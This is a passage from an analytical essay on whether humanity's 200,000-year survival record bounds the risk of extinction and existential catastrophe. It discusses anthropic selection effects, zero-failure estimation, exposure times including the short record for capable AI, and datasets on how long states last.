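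A relative likelihood of 0.1 means that if the rate were exactly 1 in 87,000, humans would have had about one chance in ten of lasting this long. It does not mean that there is a 10% chance that the true rate is above the bound. If you had thought beforehand that this rate and the baseline were equally probable, you should now favour the baseline by ten to one. But if you had started out 100 to one in favour of the higher rate, you should still favour it by ten to one. To still favour a rate as high as the stricter bound, you would have to start out more than a million to one in its favour.

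If the rate varied, the same calculation limits only its average over the whole record, so the risk could have been much higher for short periods. For example, a thousand years with a 1-in-1,000 annual risk would have left humanity with a 37% chance of surviving, so our survival is weak evidence against such a period.

### Could anyone have observed a shorter record?

Only a species that survives long enough to develop science can work out how long it has survived. Bostrom raised this worry in 2002, and *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates it with a numerical example. The example assumes a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given million years and a 10% chance that humanity would survive one.

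Imagine 2,000 planets like ours. A thousand of them have an eruption, and people survive on 100 of these. The other thousand have no eruption. Of the 1,100 planets that still have people, only one in 11 has an eruption in its past. If the inhabitants took this as the chance of an eruption, they would be too low by a factor of 5.5. If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a disaster in their past is

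PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share approaches zero as *Q* does, however common the disaster is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the disasters we could not have found in our past the anthropic shadow. They think it distorts estimates for asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes in particular, because those estimates rely heavily on evidence from Earth. The problem is smaller for exploding stars, which astronomers can also count in other galaxies.

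One response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on how long we have survived. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the ages of planets. If catastrophes that destroy whole planets were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would rarely last long enough to produce observers. Earth formed rather late, and from this the paper derives an upper limit of one such catastrophe per billion years.

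### Four models of the bias

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried instead to measure how much the selection effect could weaken their bound. They assumed that early *Homo sapiens* had to take a further step, which they called observerhood, before anyone could study the record. This step might be language, writing or science. They then recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate given that humanity reached observerhood before dying out.

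The result depends on how the step happens. In their first model, it is a single chance event that is equally likely every year, such as a mutation that made complex language possible. In the second, it is a single event that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows. The third requires several events in sequence. In the fourth, observerhood always arrives after a fixed time.

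In the single-step model, the correction is small. If the step to observerhood happens quickly, the bound hardly changes. If the step is so improbable that it would be expected to take billions of years, the likelihood becomes (1 + *μt*)e^(−μt). Setting this equal to 0.1 raises the bound from 1.2 to 1.9 extinctions per 100,000 years, or from about 0.12% to 0.19% a century. The one-in-a-million bound rises from 6.9 to 8.3 per 100,000 years.

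The correction stays small because a high extinction rate would also affect when the surviving species became observers. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years but would normally take a million to become observers. Nearly all such species die out first. The few that succeed become observers unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a short survival record. A record of 200,000 years would still be very surprising at that extinction rate.

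A fixed waiting time removes this protection, because nobody can become an observer early. If the wait is *τ* years, the likelihood is e^(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after the wait count as evidence. With a wait of 195,000 years, we would have 5,000 years of evidence, and the 0.1 bound would rise to about 4.5% a century. With a wait of 200,000 years, every extinction rate would fit the record equally well. The second and third models come close to this result if their parameters make early observers improbable enough.

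Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such settings implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in 500 million (their text gives one in 200 million, but their formula gives one in 500 million). Anyone who attributes the long record to a selection effect must accept that humanity was this lucky. They must also explain why observers did not arise early, which would have taken less luck unless early observerhood was even more improbable. For example, the several-step model needs about 16 steps to make a 200,000-year record typical at the 1-in-14,000 rate, and the chance of observerhood within the first 10,000 years is then below one in a trillion.

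Archaeology gives some support to the view that the timing was flexible. Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of them appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. If some communities could develop modern behaviour more than 100,000 years before others, a fixed timetable is hard to believe. This evidence is indirect, since dating fossils takes much more than the ability to make art and tools.

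### Does the bound need correcting at all?

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the selection effect gives us no reason to change the bound. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors tend to have few disasters in their past, but survival is also evidence that disasters are rare. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out.

We can check this with the volcano example. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods, find traces of exactly one eruption, and want to compare an eruption chance of 1/2 per period with a chance of 1/11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as probable if the chance is 1/11. Among survivors, however, finding just one eruption is about four times as probable if the chance is 1/2, which is the part the anthropic shadow argument emphasises. Together, these favour 1/11 by about 70 to one. We would get the same answer if we compared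 the same two chances for a coin that landed heads once in 11 flips.

Thomas thinks that the observerhood models leave out the same piece of evidence. They take it for granted that humanity became observers before going extinct, although this would itself have been improbable at a high extinction rate. What we actually know is that humanity has lasted *t* years and became observers within that time. The probability of both is

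P(observers within t years, given survival to t) × e^(−μt)

The first factor doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when we compare rates, leaving the original likelihood and bounds. This holds even if observers always take exactly 200,000 years to appear.

The main question is whether it matters that we couldn't have observed our own extinction. Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. She can treat humanity's long survival as evidence of a low extinction rate. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything Jill knows about both planets. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it's hard to see how that could be evidence about how often eruptions happen. Thomas acknowledges that one premise is controversial, that we should go by the known chances in the ordinary way even when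 the outcome affects how many people will ever exist.

Toby Crisford, in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), had reached a similar conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. You choose at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and have to play again. If you could learn nothing from surviving, switching guns would make no difference. But people who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive about one time in 1,000. Crisford could defend the anthropic shadow only by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets, and that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. It is unclear what "the same point" would mean for another planet.

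The Cold War raises the same question about a danger of our own making. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor (2023) considers a world where such a conflict was equally likely to carry a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction. She applies the two standard rules for reasoning about one's own existence. One treats you as a random observer within whichever universe is real, and the other also gives extra weight to universes with more observers. Under both rules, once the conflict has passed without extinction, the lower risk is 90 times as likely as the higher one, which is also the result of an ordinary calculation.

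These replies don't refute every pessimistic argument based on our position as observers. The doomsday argument, for example, infers from the number of humans born so far that the total who will ever live is unlikely to be vastly larger. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend a mild version, in which the evidence favours each possible total in inverse proportion to its size. That could be a reason to expect a shorter future, but not to distrust the length of the survival record.

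From these examples, Thomas's reply seems right to me, but the bound barely depends on it. If the single-step model is correct, the dispute is over whether the bound is 0.12% or 0.19% a century. The dispute matters much only if observers needed an almost fixed amount of time to appear.

### Checking the bound against other evidence

Other species provide a test that is less vulnerable to selection effects, since most of them could have died out without preventing us from existing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the highest published extinction rate for mammals was 1.8 per million species per year, or about 0.018% a century for a single species. Another fossil estimate was 0.4 per million, and genetic methods, which some researchers distrust, gave even lower rates.

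All of these are well below the bounds from 200,000 years of survival. The highest is slightly above the 0.1 bound from the two-million-year record, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on that bound. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, widespread and able to eat many kinds of food, although large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with a higher risk.

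Our closest relatives also lasted a long time. *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* for about 700,000. The median survival time for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Hominins seem to have died out faster than most mammals, but still slowly enough to fit the bound, and our own ancestors probably caused some of those extinctions.

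The frequency of natural disasters provides another check on the bound. If a disaster certain to kill everyone happened more often than the bound allows, something would be wrong with the bound. The table converts the intervals between disasters that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected into rough chances per century.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 0.02% |
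| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 0.002% |
| Eruption of over 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 0.6% to 0.009% |
| Flood basalt (a vast outpouring of lava) | 32 million years | 0.0003% |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 0.0001% |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 0.00006% |
| Mass extinction, counting 18 in 541 million years | 30 million years | 0.0003% |

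Only the large eruptions come close to the bounds. If they do happen every 17,000 years, they are five times as frequent as the 1-in-87,000 limit and nearly as frequent as the 1-in-14,000 limit. The evidence suggests that each one is unlikely to kill everybody, so this frequency doesn't conflict with the bounds. The largest eruption of the past two million years was at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues cited the theory that it reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, and called it perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened.

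Later evidence makes the theory less convincing. Sediment from Lake Malawi shows no sign of a severe volcanic winter in East Africa, and people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most great apes also show no sharp fall in numbers at the time, although eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions. The apes are particularly useful evidence because our existence did not depend on their survival. If Toba had nearly wiped us out and we had survived by luck, we would expect to find more damage to other species.

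These comparisons also show that the bound is loose. The 0.12% limit is about 350 times the historical frequency of mass extinctions, and the true natural risk could easily be closer to that frequency. Direct observation can reduce some estimates further. An asteroid over 1 km across strikes about once in 5,000 centuries, but astronomers have tracked about 95% of asteroids that size. Ord puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000, and many experts doubt that the smaller asteroids in this class would cause even a global catastrophe.

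### When modern conditions break the bound

The bound covers only extinction, and only from causes whose risk has stayed constant or fallen since the record began, because an increase could make it invalid. If technology and a larger population have made us safer from some natural hazards, the upper bound still holds.

Some natural hazards may have become more dangerous. A new disease that once would have died out with a single isolated group can now spread by air travel, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. We can still use the bound to estimate how much modern conditions would have to add. If someone thinks that natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping us out each year, they must believe that modern life has multiplied the risk by at least 14 under the limit of 1 in 14,000, or by at least 870 under the limit of 1 in 870,000.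 More generally, if the risk from a natural hazard is now more than twice the bound, the natural part must be less than half of the total, so most of the risk comes from human activity.

Researchers still usually quote the 2019 figures. The risk researcher Seth Baum has objected that the figures don't account for how a natural disaster might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

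Humanity's long survival provides hardly any evidence that wholly new dangers are unlikely to cause extinction. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, then even the low end of Kennedy's odds for the Cuban missile crisis, one in three, implies a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction in 1962. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that this is more than four times their most cautious bound. They conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit this is far more speculative than the bound. In *The Precipice*, Ord also attributes nearly all of the existential risk he expects this century to human activity.

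Such a high figure is consistent with our long survival. One year at 1 in 3,000 would have reduced humanity's chance of lasting until today by only about 0.03%, too little to detect from the length of the record. The same formula gives much weaker limits when we apply it only to the decades since nuclear weapons were invented.

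## What quantity would a base-rate argument have to bound instead?

To show that existential catastrophe is unlikely, a base-rate argument would have to bound the combined rate of everything that could permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Extinction is one part of that total. The rest comes from events that were impossible for most of human history, such as the fall of a global civilisation, so we have far fewer years of evidence about them.

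### The rate as a sum

Write *h* for the hazard rate of an event and *q* for the chance that its effects are permanent. The hazard rate of existential catastrophe is then

h(existential catastrophe) = h(extinction) + h(collapse) × q(no recovery) + h(loss of control) × q(permanent) + h(flawed lock-in)

The two middle terms are products because people might rebuild after a collapse or regain control after losing it. If global civilisation collapsed at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year and survivors failed to rebuild one time in ten, the rate of unrecoverable collapse would be 1 in 100,000 a year. The last term, which covers a flawed civilisation becoming locked in, needs no factor for failed recovery because a lock-in is by definition very unlikely to be reversed.

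The sum works only if we count each catastrophe once. An AI takeover that produced a rich but almost worthless civilisation would fit both of the last two terms, and a collapse whose last survivors died out 10,000 years later could count as either collapse or extinction. A simple rule is to classify each case by the event that first destroyed the potential, so the takeover counts as a loss of control and the slow extinction as a collapse. Strictly, we should also multiply the third term by the chance that a permanent loss of control would destroy most of humanity's potential, since it would not necessarily do so.

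The chance of no recovery is easier to assume than to justify. Bostrom thinks one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why people wouldn't rebuild. That chance also has to include an endless cycle of recovery and collapse. Bostrom argues that such a cycle would need a special kind of cause, strong enough to bring down global civilisation, too weak to kill everybody, and able to strike again each time people rebuilt. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, mentions solar storms that destroy electrical infrastructure every few centuries as a candidate.

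An upper bound on the sum requires an upper bound on every term. It helps the defender of a base-rate argument that *q* can't be greater than 1. Any upper bound on the rate of collapse is therefore also an upper bound on the rate of unrecoverable collapse, even if we know nothing about how often people recover.

### Measuring the value lost

The sum treats an outcome that destroys 95% of the future's value as equal to one that destroys all of it, and it ignores losses that fall just short of the threshold. We could instead ask what share of the future's value we should expect to lose. Baum supplies the missing ingredient, the moral weight *w* of a catastrophe *c*:

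w(c) = expected value lost if *c* happens / expected value lost if humanity goes extinct

Extinction has a weight of 1. A disaster from which humanity fully recovers has a long-term weight close to 0, and an outcome worse than extinction would have a weight above 1. In terms of weight, an event is an existential catastrophe under Greaves's test from earlier if its weight exceeds α.

The weight depends on how far ahead we look. Baum adds up well-being over a period that could be as long as 10¹⁰⁰ years and counts it equally whenever it occurs. Someone who cared only about the near future would give a weight of about 0.5 to a disaster that killed half the population. Counted over the long run, the weight of the same disaster would depend almost entirely on what the survivors and their descendants did.

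Baum does not put a number on the weight of a collapse. An earlier paper took figures for a similar quantity from a survey of people at a conference presentation, and he advises treating these with scepticism. But he argues that when we know so little, we shouldn't assume the weight is close to either 0 or 1. If it is small, humanity's long survival suggests that natural catastrophes pose little long-term risk, but if it is large, most of that reasoning no longer applies, because natural disasters are more likely to cause a collapse than extinction.

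The expected loss is each outcome's probability multiplied by its weight, summed over all outcomes. The inputs in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Chance this century | Chance of no recovery | Weight if permanent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.1% | 100% | 1 | 0.10% |
| Collapse | 2% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.19% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 5% | 100% | 0.6 | 3.00% |
| Total | | | | 3.29% |

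Extinction accounts for only about 3% of the expected loss. Eliminating it would reduce the total from 3.29% to 3.19%. A critic could rightly object that the total depends mostly on the 5% for disempowerment. If we replace that 5% with 0.05%, the total falls to 0.32%, and extinction accounts for nearly a third of it. We can't use the survival record to choose between 5% and 0.05%.

With the same inputs, lowering α from 90% to 50% raises the probability of an existential catastrophe from 0.3% to 5.3% but leaves the expected loss at 3.29%. The probability rises because disempowerment, which has a weight of 0.6, qualifies as an existential catastrophe at 50% but not at 90%.

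The targets also respond differently to improvements. Suppose better safeguards made disempowerment less bad, reducing its weight from 0.6 to 0.45. With α at 50%, the probability of existential catastrophe would drop from 5.3% to 0.3%, even though disempowerment would be no less likely. The expected loss would fall only from 3.29% to 2.54%. If the safeguards reduced the weight to 0.55 instead, the probability of existential catastrophe would not change.

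Expected loss is the better guide to how much is at stake, but it is harder to bound because it includes temporary setbacks and permanent losses too small to count as catastrophes. For example, a collapse that delayed humanity's progress by a few thousand years would increase expected loss without adding to the sum of hazard rates.

### How long has each outcome been possible?

The bound from humanity's survival was ln(10)/*t*, where *t* was the number of years without an extinction. We can use the same formula for any other outcome that hasn't happened, but *t* must then be the exposure time, the period during which the outcome could have happened and people would have noticed it.

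The relevant survival record can be much shorter than the age of the hazard, as it is for solar storms. A huge storm disrupted telegraph systems in 1859, and another of similar size struck in 1921. Baum cites estimates that such storms occur about once every 100, 150 or 500 years. At those rates, humans must have lived through between 400 and 2,000 of them, nearly all without harm because there were no wires to damage. These storms therefore provide almost no evidence about what one would do to a society that depends on electricity. The same problem applies to ice ages, since people have lived through one or two full glacial cycles but civilisation has yet to go through any.

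The table applies the formula to five exposure times. Its last column uses a different formula, explained below.

| What must exist for the event to be possible | Years without it | Upper bound per year | Upper bound per century | Baum's estimate per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (natural extinction) | 200,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Civilisation of any kind | 10,000 | 0.02% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
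| Industrial society | 250 | 0.9% | 60% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 2.8% | 94% | 34% |
| Capable AI systems | 4 | 44% | over 99.99% | over 99.9% |

The 10,000-year figure makes the base-rate argument look stronger than it is. For most of that time there were many separate civilisations, and when one fell, others carried on. Baum notes that modern global civilisation is radically different from the earlier ones and is still changing quickly. For the collapse of a single industrial economy that feeds billions of people, 250 years is closer to the right exposure time, though probably still too long.

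The last row starts at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Those four years are weak evidence about the yearly chance of permanently losing control to AI systems. The chance of getting through four years without losing control is about 96% if the yearly chance is 1%, and 99.96% if it is 0.01%. The evidence therefore favours the lower rate by only 1.04 to one, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be 51% confident in the lower one.

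Even this calculation assumes that the danger was the same in all four years. If the danger grows as systems become more capable, the early years count for much less than the later ones. Counting uses of AI instead of years would produce a far longer record, but the uses are not independent trials, because copies of a model share the same faults. And a billion conversations with a system too weak to take control are little evidence about one that could.

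### A loose bound is not a high risk

The 94% for nuclear weapons means that 81 years is too short a record to rule out a rate that high, not that nuclear weapons will probably destroy civilisation this century.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates the difference with a medical example. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new dye on 167 patients, and none of them reacts. The "rule of three", which statisticians often use in such cases, puts the upper bound at 3/*n* after *n* trials without an event. (This is almost the same as our formula with a standard of 0.05 instead of 0.1, since ln(20) is about 3.) The upper bound for the new dye is 3/167, or 1.8%. That is 12 times the known risk of the old dye, but it would be silly to conclude that the new one is more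 dangerous, because the bound is high only because so few patients have received it.

Using an upper bound as an estimate can also lead to mistakes in the opposite direction from the one intended. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. Calculating her chance of having the disorder required the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% for that rate, which implied a 1.8% chance that Casey had the disorder. The researchers' best estimate of the rate, which drew on what medical experts knew about the test, was about 0.007% and gave a chance of 5.3%. The upper bound was meant to be cautious, but using it understated the danger to her by a factor of nearly three. Similarly, someone who used 94% as the actual risk from nuclear weapons might neglect other risks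 that are larger.

Baum uses an estimate instead of a bound. After *n* periods without an event, he puts its probability in the next period at

P = 1 / (3n)

With 200,000 years of survival, this gives about 2 in a million a year, or 0.2% per millennium. With the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and Baum's paper, it gives about 0.4% a year. Our upper bound is roughly seven times his estimate for the same record, at least when the yearly risk is small.

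The 0.4% is high because the record is short, so it isn't evidence that nuclear weapons are dangerous. The formula would give the same 0.4% to the risk that the microwave oven, also invented in 1945, will wipe out humanity. For a four-year record, the estimate is 1 in 12 a year, which makes the event almost certain within a century. Nobody should believe that of a technology merely because it is new. Baum uses the formula mainly to set out the argument from humanity's long survival, and then criticises its assumption that the risk has stayed constant.

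Other formulas give different estimates. *Estimation from Zero‐Failure Data* (Bailey 1997) compared five and found that their estimates varied by a factor of about eight, even when there were many trials. *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (Quigley and Revie 2011) proposed one that Baum gives as 1/(2.5*n*), and argued that three standard methods are too pessimistic. A factor of eight hardly matters with 200,000 years of data, because every estimate is tiny, but with 81 years it can be the difference between a modest risk and an alarming one.

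### Nobody has seen a permanent loss

Even with a much longer record, it would be difficult to bound the terms that depend on permanence, because history stops at the present. If people recovered from a collapse, it wasn't permanent, and if they haven't recovered, all we know is how long it has lasted so far. Statisticians call such data censored. When a five-year medical trial ends, for example, doctors know that a surviving patient lived for at least five years, but not how much longer the patient will live.

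A regime that has held power for 300 years might be permanent, or it might have a constant chance of falling each year and last 1,000 years on average. In the second case, it had a 74% chance of lasting this long (e^−0.3), so the 300 years favour permanence by only about 1.35 to one. After 3,000 years, the evidence would favour permanence by 20 to one, but it still wouldn't distinguish a permanent regime from one that lasts a million years on average.

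For this reason, nobody could ever have recorded a proven case of permanent collapse or permanent dictatorship, so the absence of such cases is not evidence that they are rare. We can count recoveries, though, and these give a bound on *q*. If people had recovered from all of 20 independent collapses, the chance of no recovery could still be as high as 11% by the 0.1 standard used above. Modern global civilisation has never collapsed, which helps us bound the rate of collapse but leaves us with no recoveries to count, and so no direct evidence about what would follow a collapse.

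### A loss that people might miss

The formula also assumes that we would have noticed the event, which is safe to assume for extinction but not for a lock-in, as Greaves's Secret lock-in case showed.

Let *d* be the chance that people would have noticed a permanent loss by now if one had occurred. A permanent loss can happen only once, so if its hazard rate is μ, the probability that we have noticed nothing after *t* years is

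1 − d × (1 − e^(−μt))

If *d* is 100%, this reduces to the usual e^(−μt). But if *d* is 50%, we would have at least an even chance of seeing nothing wrong, however high the rate, so the 0.1 standard gives no upper bound. It gives one only if *d* is above 90%. At 95%, the bound is about 28% higher than the one in the table.

In an example from Thomas, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches, which gives her little or no evidence about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is *not* like Sarah's catch, but the comparison does work for a hidden lock-in, because people would be here and see much the same things whether or not it had happened.

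Less extreme harms can disappear from the record too. Baum suggests that early pandemics could have caused neurological damage without leaving a noticeable trace, if people didn't pass the damage on to their children. That would not have been an existential catastrophe, but similar damage today could leave too few people able to keep a complex society running.

### Selection effects when people survive

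Outcomes with survivors avoid one of the problems that affect extinction. Ćirković and colleagues measure the supposed anthropic bias by an overconfidence factor, which is the true chance of a disaster divided by the chance that survivors would infer from their past:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

*P* is again the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance that observers survive it. With *P* at 50% and *Q* at 10%, the factor is 5.5, as in the volcano example. If *Q* is 50%, the factor falls to 1.5. If everyone survives, *Q* and the factor are both 1, so there is no bias to correct. This would be true of disempowerment that left people alive and able to study their past. The fact that such disempowerment hasn't happened is therefore ordinary evidence, but it covers only four years.

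Collapse is harder to classify. After a permanent collapse there might be plenty of people but no archaeologists, and so no observers as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues define them. *Q* would then be low even though humanity had not gone extinct. Their definition isn't limited to biological species, so machines that replaced humans could also count as observers.

If we think of ourselves as random members of all the people who might have existed, the number of survivors also matters. A nuclear war that killed nine-tenths of humanity would leave a tenth as many people to look back on it. If half of all worlds had such a war, only one observer in 11 would find it in their past, the same result as for the volcano. Baum leaves past catastrophes that would have killed most but not all people to future research. If Thomas is right, however, the correction is unnecessary whatever the value of *Q*.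 For outcomes that people survive, the chance of not noticing a loss seems a more serious problem than the effect of the loss on the number of observers.

### Who has to make the case?

A defender of base rates can accept all of this and still think the burden of proof lies with the pessimists. If the record doesn't give us a useful bound, we have to begin with a prior, the probability we assign before looking at the evidence. No invention has yet destroyed humanity's future. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of doing so is predicting a sharp break with the past and ought to explain what will be different this time, while the sceptic doesn't need a detailed theory of why things will go well.

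This makes a good deal of sense. A short record doesn't make every frightening story probable, and a claim of 20% does need a reason. But the low probability now comes from a prior about new inventions, not from the 200,000 years of survival. We can reasonably ask why advanced AI belongs in the same reference class as the railway and the radio. Some people who worry about AI instead class it with the arrival of a more intelligent species, and conclude that the burden of proof lies with the optimists. Who bears the burden depends on which comparison we choose, so we can't use the burden of proof to choose between them.

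There is also no neutral prior to use instead. Winkler and colleagues show that several priors meant to express ignorance give very different results when an event has never happened. We can apply three of them to a four-year record without the event. A uniform prior, which treats every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives a 17% chance that the event will happen in the fifth year. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 10%. A third, which concentrates nearly all its weight near 0 and 1, can give 0.25% or less. In most problems, plentiful data would soon make these answers converge, but here they differ by a factor of about 70.

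Winkler and colleagues recommend using a prior based on existing knowledge. For the new dye, they assumed an average risk equal to that of the old one and a 95% chance that the true risk was less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit was 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three. The low prior was sensible because doctors already had long experience with a similar dye. Sceptics could cite the reassuring result as support, but they would need similar grounds for a low prior on existential risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay sceptical of such forecasts, argues that existential risk from AI has no reference class, so estimates based on past observations are unreliable. If so, the objection applies equally to an estimate of 0.1% drawn from the past and to one of 20%.

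Bostrom answers the burden-of-proof argument by saying that risk depends on what we know. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it turns out to be empty. He adds that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. But the example doesn't show that the risk is high. How worried we should be about the cave depends on how common lions are in the area, which is a base rate. Bostrom's own test, whether the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit, also requires a probability.

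His point about flawed arguments is more useful. Suppose that a base-rate argument puts the risk of some catastrophe at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 2%. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.11%

This is 11 times the original figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The same method can also lower a pessimistic estimate. If an argument for a 50% risk has an even chance of being worthless, and the risk would otherwise be 1%, the overall figure falls to about 25%.

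A weak argument for danger is also not, by itself, evidence of safety. If you think something has a 1% chance and somebody gives you an unconvincing reason to expect it, you should normally stay close to 1%. You should go lower only if you would have expected a better argument had the danger been real.

In Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' study for the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Four years without a catastrophe can do very little to settle this disagreement, which comes almost entirely from different priors and views of how AI will develop. The sceptics therefore have to defend their estimate as much as the concerned group does.

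## What does history show about collapse and recovery?

The risk of an unrecoverable collapse depends on the chance that civilisation collapses and the chance that the survivors never rebuild it. Historians know of hundreds of states that fell and of regions that later recovered, but no global civilisation has collapsed. Any estimate of today's risk therefore has to extrapolate from smaller disasters.

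### A species can survive what a civilisation may not

Baum argues that our species' long survival is very weak evidence of how modern civilisation would cope with a natural disaster, since civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. An asteroid impact that stunted plant growth around the world for several years might have starved many foragers, but the rest would have gone on foraging. Baum thinks it plausible that humans lived through frequent impacts of this kind. The same impact today could bring down a society whose cities depend on regular harvests.

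Very large eruptions are a similar case. Baum counts four in the past 100,000 years, including Toba, that threw out roughly a trillion tonnes of material or more. All four happened before farming began. If such eruptions come about once every 17,000 years, civilisation had a 55% chance of getting through 10,000 years without one. Civilisation's survival so far is therefore no evidence that it could withstand one.

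A much smaller eruption can now cause trouble that was once impossible. In 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull threw out about 500 million tonnes of material, a 20,000th as much as Toba, stopping air travel across northern Europe. Baum cites a study that identified seven places where an eruption could do outsized harm. They include the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, and Taiwan, a major producer of semiconductors.

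Solar storms also do nearly all their damage through technology. In 1967 one interfered with the American missile-warning system in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming their radar before an attack. The storm might thus have helped to start a nuclear war. Storms can also knock out power grids. Some studies estimate that a repeat of the 1859 storm would cause trillions of dollars of damage, which would take several years to repair. Baum acknowledges that this research doesn't point to a collapse of civilisation, but nobody has studied the question directly, and stronger storms struck in 660 BC, AD 775 and AD 994.

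Modern civilisation also has protections that early humans lacked, such as medicine and a much larger and more widespread population. Baum concludes only that researchers have to work out what each hazard would do to today's world, and doesn't claim that a natural collapse is likely.

### How long do states last?

Researchers usually measure how often societies fall by counting states, because the end of a state is easier to date than the end of a civilisation. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) covers more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties in 3100 BC to 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources by force from the people of a territory and impose rules on them.

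Earlier studies were much smaller. Arbesman analysed 42 empires up to AD 600 and found that the risk of ending was the same at every age, so an empire was as likely to fall at 20 years old as at 200. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied a larger sample and found that a state's risk of ending rises steeply for about two centuries and then levels off. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. By comparison, a human's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

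That result comes from 324 states in Kemp's dataset, dating from 2000 BC to AD 1800. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), a separate database of 291 societies gave a similar result. Scheffer's team left out the most recent states, partly because many still exist and modern states work so differently. Scheffer told the Dutch university magazine Resource (*Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, 2023) that the form of government made very little difference to a state's chances of survival.

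Many of these endings were not collapses in the usual sense. Kemp's dataset includes Rome's change from republic to empire and the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another, as well as cases where political and economic institutions fell apart. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) warns users not to treat every entry as a disaster. It also describes a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. But a conquered country can keep its farms, cities and books for much longer than that. The dataset also leaves out 30 societies because their dates were too uncertain or because they may not have been states. These exclusions remove some of the most famous collapses, including those of the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Minoan Crete.

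Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) analyses 324 regimes and empires that fell. ZME Science's *Self-termination is most likely* puts his evidence at more than 400 societal collapses and reports his view that today's civilisation will most likely destroy itself. Data on how long past regimes lasted can't support that forecast alone, because the dataset doesn't yet separate real collapses from changes of ruler. Kemp's case therefore depends on his arguments about modern weapons and reckless leaders.

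Some collapses left most people better off. By one calculation that Resilience quotes, inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of its theoretical maximum, the level at which one person would hold all the surplus wealth. The end of such a state is not necessarily a loss of humanity's potential.

### From single states to a global civilisation

Even with a perfect list of regional collapses, we couldn't calculate the rate of global collapse. If states lasted 200 years on average and their risk were constant, each would have about a 39% chance of ending in a given century. The chance that ten of them would all end in the same century would be about 1 in 11,000 if their fates were independent, but 39% if they always ended together. Modern countries are somewhere between these extremes, and we can't use the lifespans of ancient states to work out where.

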